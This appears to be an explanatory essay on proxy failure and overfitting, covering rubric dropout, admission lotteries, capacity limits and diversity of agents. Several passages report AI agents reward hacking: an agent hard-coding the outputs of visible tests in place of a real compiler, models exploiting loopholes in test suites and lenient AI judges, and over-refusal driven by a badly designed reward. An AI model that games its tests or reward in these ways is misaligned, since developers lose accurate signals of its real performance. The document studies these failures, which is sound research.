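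The statistician could also subtract 10 from every score. This would make the predictions accurate again, but people would still have to alter their data, because anyone who stayed honest would score 10 points too low. Everyone would spend 5 on altering data just to receive an accurate score. Hennessy and Goodhart show that a statistician who cares only about accuracy ignores this waste and so chooses a weaker penalty than would be best for society. This is an argument for regulating scoring formulas, though the result assumes that altering data costs everyone the same and that the statistician knows how much.

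### Grading on a random part of the rubric

Noise can have the same effect as a penalty. Adding random noise of variance s² to the inputs of a linear model raises its average squared error by s² times the sum of its squared weights, so training keeps the weights small. Machine-learning researchers also add noise to a model's parameters and internal state. Dropout, a common method, switches off random units of a network during training so that the network cannot rely on any one of them.

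*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo et al., 2026) applies the idea to the reward. For tasks without an answer key, such as medical advice, developers often write a list of criteria for each question and have an AI judge check answers against it. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that an answer meets. A policy can learn easy ways to satisfy generic criteria, such as opening every answer with a tidy summary to count as "well-organized".

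Rubric Dropout removes a random set of criteria at each training step and always keeps at least three. All answers to the same question in one step face the same criteria, so their rewards remain comparable. The researchers trained models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical and science questions. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge from another developer supplied a gold score on a separate set of questions, using the full rubric. The results for the largest model, in percent, were:

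| Questions | Criteria dropped | Peak gold score | Average gold score, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | None | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Science | About 30% | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| Science | About 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 |
| Medical | None | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Medical | About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 |
| Medical | About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 |

Dropout improved the late gold score by up to 7 points but barely changed the peak, which suggests that it mainly slows the later decline. On the science questions, the gold score fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600 without dropout, and 16.4 points with half of the criteria dropped. The advantage persisted with longer training. A developer who could stop the science run without dropout at its peak would get a gold score of 67.5, ten points more than the late average with dropout. Dropout is therefore most useful to developers who cannot check the gold score often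 enough to stop at the peak.

The researchers ran each condition once, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse on the medical questions than dropping none, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered every aspect of a good answer.

Duplicate criteria also weaken the method. If three criteria require the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues got better results by grouping similar criteria and dropping them together.

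### A lottery for admissions

For competitive schools and jobs, Sohl-Dickstein proposes ranking the candidates and then drawing at random, with chances proportional to 1/(k + rank), where k is roughly the number of top-tier candidates. With 100 candidates and k = 10, the chances on a single draw are:

| Rank | Chance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9% |
| 2 | 3.5% |
| 10 | 2.1% |
| 11 | 2.0% |
| 100 | 0.4% |

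Under a fixed cutoff at ten places, moving from rank 11 to rank 10 turns a rejection into an admission. In the lottery, the same move raises the chance of admission by a tenth of a percentage point on one draw, or about one point if the school fills ten places this way. Candidates around rank 10 therefore gain little by gaming the ranking. But the incentive remains, and it is now strongest at the top, where moving from rank 2 to rank 1 adds three times as much. Under the cutoff, those two candidates were safe and could stop polishing their applications.

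The drawback is that the top ten candidates together have only a 28% chance of winning a given draw. If the ranking is accurate, the school loses a lot of talent. If it mostly reflects coaching, the school loses less and may gain some of the unconventional candidates Sohl-Dickstein hopes for.

In *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, Braverman and Garg (2020) analyze when this trade is worthwhile. In their model, each person has a single score and can pay to change it without becoming better qualified. They define efficiency as the accuracy of the decisions minus what qualified people spend on changing their scores. They prove that at least one of the most efficient rules gives nobody a reason to change their score. Under such a rule, the chance of acceptance never rises between two scores by more than the cost of moving from one to the other. The proof assumes that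 lowering a score is free and that a direct move never costs more than the same move in stages.

In their simplest example, half the applicants are qualified and score 2, and the other half are unqualified and score 1. Acceptance is worth 1, and faking a score of 2 costs 0.5. If the school accepts everyone with a 2, all the unqualified applicants fake it, and the school is right half the time. If it also accepts half of the 1s, chosen at random, faking raises an applicant's chance by only 0.5. That gain equals the cost of faking, so nobody does it, and the school is right 75% of the time. If scores above 2 were possible, the school could raise its cutoff until faking cost too much, but qualified applicants would then have to spend money to reach it.

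This promise is hard to keep, because once everyone has applied honestly, the school can see exactly who is qualified and would do better to cancel the lottery. Applicants who expect this will fake their scores after all. Faking is also more likely to succeed when schools compete. If ten schools each accept half of the applicants who score 1, an unqualified applicant who fakes a 1 and applies to all of them has a 99.9% chance of getting in somewhere. Braverman and Garg therefore suggest making the scores themselves noisier, for example by restricting what schools may learn about applicants, since a school cannot remove the noise if it never had the exact scores. In some of their examples, a fixed cutoff on noisy scores is more accurate than any fixed cutoff on exact ones.

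Some research funders use a partial lottery, funding the best proposals, rejecting the weakest and drawing lots among the rest. Suppose a funder with 100 applicants and ten grants funds the top five and draws the other five from ranks 6 to 25. The top ten then receive 6.25 grants on average, compared with fewer than three under the essay's formula. But this creates two cutoffs in place of one. Moving from rank 26 to 25 raises an applicant's chance from 0 to 25%, and moving from 6 to 5 raises it from 25% to 100%. Applicants near either cutoff still have a reason to polish their proposals, so a partial lottery should save less effort than one in which the chance changes gradually with rank. Comparing the hours applicants spend before and after a funder adopts a partial lottery would show how much effort it saves.

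### Quizzes, trades and ballots

Of Sohl-Dickstein's proposals, randomly timed quizzes are the closest to Rubric Dropout. Students know that a quiz will come but not when, so cramming for one date no longer works. The teacher also has little reason to break the promise of random timing, so the policy is easier to sustain than an admissions lottery.

He also proposes that exchanges add random delays to trade processing, with a standard deviation of about a second. If the delays are normally distributed, a trader whose order arrives a millisecond before a rival's goes first only 50.03% of the time, so paying for a slightly faster connection gains almost nothing. But a trader who sends ten copies of an order would beat a rival's single order 91% of the time. The exchange would therefore have to limit duplicates, just as the court would have to find out who owns shell companies.

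His last idea is to randomize the voting system on election day, for instance by choosing between ranked-choice and first-past-the-post ballots or by changing the weight of each district. Candidates could then no longer tailor their positions to one pivotal minority. He doesn't claim that all of these ideas are good, and an obvious problem with this one is that a candidate who lost under the system drawn but would have won under another would have a reason to reject the result.

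## Limiting capacity or increasing it

The essay's last two remedies are opposites, but both follow from Sohl-Dickstein's claim that extreme overfitting is most likely when a model's capacity roughly matches the complexity of the proxy task. A much weaker model can't get far enough on the proxy to do harm, while a much stronger one can satisfy the proxy without behaving strangely elsewhere. He considers the two matched when the number of parameters is within "a few orders of magnitude" of the number of training examples. This range is loose, since the largest model in his own figure has three orders of magnitude more parameters than training examples.

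### Ten points and three models

The figure shows three models fitted to the same ten points. The model with 4 parameters cannot pass through all ten, so its fit is a smooth curve near them. The model with 10,000 parameters passes through every point and stays smooth in between. The model with 10 parameters also passes through every point, but it swings to extreme values away from them, so its predictions for new inputs would be very poor.

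Fitting ten points with ten parameters means solving ten equations in ten unknowns, which normally have only one solution, and it may be extreme. With 10,000 parameters, infinitely many solutions fit the points, and the usual training method tends to find one with small parameters, which gives a smoother curve.

The same thing happens with two data points. The model again predicts exam points from the study hours that a student and a parent each report. The first student and parent both report 1 hour, and the student scores 1 point. The second student reports 1 hour, the parent reports 1.1, and the student scores 2 points. Only the second student has a tutor. The last column shows the prediction for a new student without a tutor, who reports 1 hour while the parent reports half an hour.

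| Inputs the model uses | Weights | Error on each known student | Prediction for the new student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's report | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Both reports | −9 and 10 | 0 | −4 |
| Both reports and the tutor | 0.45, 0.55 and 0.95 | 0 | 0.73 |

With two weights, only −9 and 10 fit both students. With three, many combinations fit, and the table shows the one with the smallest sum of squares.

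*Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018) named this pattern double descent. As a model gains parameters, its error on new data falls, then rises to a peak where the model can only just fit all its training data, and then falls again. Sohl-Dickstein's figure uses random-feature models, in which training adjusts only the last layer. For these, *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) puts the peak where the number of parameters equals the number of training examples, and the lowest error where parameters far outnumber examples.

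The peak matters less in practice than the figure suggests. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, point out that researchers no longer expect it when training includes suitable regularization or early stopping. The peak also generally doesn't appear in studies of how language models improve with size. A developer who already uses those remedies therefore has little reason to avoid a mid-sized model.

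Extra capacity can also fail, for example in diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. In *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models*, Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026) trained models with about 29,000 to 240 million parameters on up to 8,192 photographs of faces. Their experiments and theory show that, without regularization, the error on new images falls a second time but stays above its earlier minimum.

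The reason is that typical systems train on each image about 2,000 times, with different noise each time. The best way to remove noise from those images is to memorize them, and a larger model gets closer to doing so. With early stopping, the largest models performed best, so extra capacity helped here only when combined with another remedy.

### Lobbyists, cameras and clean energy

To limit capacity in society, Sohl-Dickstein suggests limiting campaign finance, capping the size of certain organizations (such as ten people in any lobbying group), and capping the parameters or training compute of any AI system. Training compute is the number of calculations used to train a model. The lobbying cap has the same weakness as the court fee, because 100 lobbyists could form ten groups. Headcount is also a weaker measure of capacity now that ten people can use AI agents.

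His most extreme example of increasing capacity is to abolish privacy. The law would require every database to be open to the public and every building to have cameras, so that people could trust each other perfectly. He says this would be dystopian by his own values. He also suggests basic research in clean energy, as many complex trading instruments as possible, and the largest possible AI model for every task. He bases the trading idea on an analogy with complex ecosystems, which he says are more stable.

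Clean energy is the most convincing of these because it removes a specific trade-off. Burning more fuel for growth damages the climate, but cheap clean energy could give a country the same growth without the damage. Most other increases in capacity just make an organization better at pursuing its existing goals. Sohl-Dickstein says that increasing capacity works surprisingly well in machine learning, but warns that blindly making institutions better at pursuing misaligned goals is "a terrible idea".

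Institutions lack two things that protect large models from overfitting. Training tends to favor small parameters, but a company that hires more lobbyists has no similar tendency to choose the mildest strategy that works. Also, a model can't improve further on its proxy once it fits all its training data, whereas a company whose proxy is profit can always earn more, so it can keep using extra capacity to pursue it.

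If institutions have a peak in error like the one in double descent, either a partial cut or a partial increase in capacity could make results worse. In the table above, removing one of three weights changes the prediction from 0.73 to −4. Similarly, a legislature that halves a powerful agency's budget might leave it just capable enough to meet its targets by extreme means. Nobody knows whether institutions have such a peak, or where it would be.

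In a footnote, Sohl-Dickstein adds that using the largest possible model may not reassure anyone worried about misaligned AGI, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities or better that pursues the wrong goals. The laws of physics, rather than the size of the model or its training data, might limit what a sufficiently strong AI can do. He doesn't explain why this matters, but one possible reason is that such an AI would compete with people for energy and materials, so pursuing its proxy would still harm them.

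### Do larger models exploit proxies less?

Experiments from 2026 give conflicting answers. The answer most favorable to large models comes from *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), which gave coding agents 30 tasks, ranging from a file parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately, while hidden tests checked whether the features worked together. All the models passed nearly all the visible tests, but the weaker ones failed more of the hidden tests, and even the strongest did worse on the hidden tests than on the visible ones. The researchers ranked models by their scores on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, so the result concerns general ability rather than size itself.

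Some of the gap between visible and hidden test scores came from cheating. One agent, asked to build a C compiler, stored the expected outputs of the visible tests in a 2,900-line table. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, it had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search procedure kept the version with the higher visible score.

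Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent wrote features that worked separately but not together. One database program, for example, passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. A stronger model can close that kind of gap by writing better code, so the result does not show that stronger models are less likely to cheat.

When cheating takes skill, larger models can do more of it. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained models on programming problems whose incomplete tests had three loopholes. One loophole let a program return an object that counted as equal to any expected answer. They used a complete set of tests as the gold score, and counted a solution as a hack if it scored at least 80% on the flawed tests but less than 10% on the complete ones.

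By the end of training, hacks made up 8% of the solutions from a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 48% at 7 billion and 65% at 14 billion. The researchers also showed each model a fixed set of hacks and asked it to assess each solution, predict its test results and explain the loophole. The smallest model did all three correctly in 10% of cases, compared with 62% and 78% for the larger two. It probably hacked so little because it rarely understood the loopholes. The comparison between the larger models is less certain, because the largest had extra training to follow instructions and the middle one apparently did not.

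In a third experiment, policy size made almost no difference to reward hacking. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters to answer medical questions. A weak AI judge checked the answers against a list of criteria. Whenever the judge gave credit for a criterion the policy had not met before, a panel of three stronger models reviewed the decision. At all three sizes, the panel unanimously rejected about 39% of new credits early in training and about 25 percentage points more by the end. Gao and colleagues similarly found that policy size barely moved the peak of the gold score.

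The quality of the judge mattered far more. The researchers tried a stronger judge only on the smallest policy. With that judge, the panel rejected 15% to 21% of new medical credits, with no upward trend.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, varied both model size and reward. Their models had to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. One reward looked only at the form of the answer and strongly favored refusals. The other also checked for keywords from a reference answer. A much larger model then judged what share of the answers were hacks:

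| Parameters | Reward for form only | Reward with reference answers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% |

Larger models hacked less under both rewards. But with the form-only reward, 54.9% of the largest model's answers were still worse than those it gave before reinforcement learning. The better reward reduced that to 26.4%. A model with 4 billion parameters also hacked less under the better reward than one with 32 billion did under the form-only reward, so a developer who can make only one change should probably improve the reward rather than enlarge the model. The researchers tested a single family of models, and their gold score came from an AI judge that may be biased.

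### What extra capacity cannot correct

This disagreement arises partly because proxies differ from goals for different reasons. Visible software tests check only a sample of what a program must do. A correct program passes both the visible and the hidden tests, and a more capable model is more likely to write one. A reward that favors refusals measures the wrong thing, so even a model that maximizes it will refuse harmless questions.

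Two of the results fit this explanation less well. Memorization in diffusion models comes from a small sample, but extra capacity alone made it worse, because a model can get the best possible score on the training images only by copying them. In the experiment by Beigi and colleagues, a correct program would also have passed the flawed tests, but larger models still hacked more, presumably because exploiting the loopholes was easier than solving the problems.

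Extra capacity makes a model better both at the task and at finding loopholes. It should help most when failures come from a lack of skill and the model can earn a top score by doing the task properly. It is likely to hurt when the proxy has loopholes that smaller models cannot find. A developer can check for this by inspecting high-scoring answers from models of several sizes before choosing the largest.

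### Ceilings, thresholds and pauses

Sohl-Dickstein's ceiling on training compute would ban training models above a certain size. The EU AI Act allows developers to train models of any size, but presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025.

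In March 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause would limit capacity only while it lasted, but it might give researchers time to improve their proxies.

A ceiling at the EU threshold would not have prevented the hacking in these experiments. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, of text. A model with 14 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training text would need about 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations, a sixth of the threshold. A model of that size produced hacks 65% of the time. A ceiling low enough to keep models from being able to exploit such loopholes would also rule out much useful work.

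A better argument for a ceiling is that a weaker model can do less damage when it exploits a proxy. None of the four experiments on model size tested this, because they counted hacks and measured the quality of answers, not the harm a hack could cause.

### A changing mix of agents

Diversity is a remedy that the essay does not list. Kurth-Nelson, Sullivan and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic diversity is the answer to proxy failure*, cite the essay and argue that a diverse and changing pool of agents limits the harm from any single proxy. Suppose ten research funders each judge laboratories by a different measure. A laboratory that games one measure can win money from only one funder, whereas it could win money from all ten if they used the same measure.

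Most of the examples come from biology and psychology. Separate brain circuits drive the search for food, water and mates, and each of these goals is an imperfect proxy for evolutionary fitness. The goals work well in balance, but in addiction one takes over. Sexual reproduction reshuffles genes in every generation, so a gene has to work with many different partners, like a unit in a network trained with dropout.

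Diversity also depends on some separation. Kurth-Nelson and colleagues cite evidence that groups perform better when people work on a problem alone before combining their solutions, and worse when they communicate too much. They therefore warn against constant exchange of information and concentrating AI in one place, and recommend AI systems with different objectives. This advice conflicts with two of Sohl-Dickstein's examples of increased capacity. Total transparency would remove the separation, and using the largest model for every task would spread the same errors everywhere.

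Diversity does not help with errors that the agents share, as Rentschler and Roberts found with their four AI judges. But their pool of judges was fixed, and the commentary recommends one that keeps changing. A direct test would be to train one policy against a fixed set of judges and another against a set that regularly gains and loses members, then compare the two policies' gold scores.
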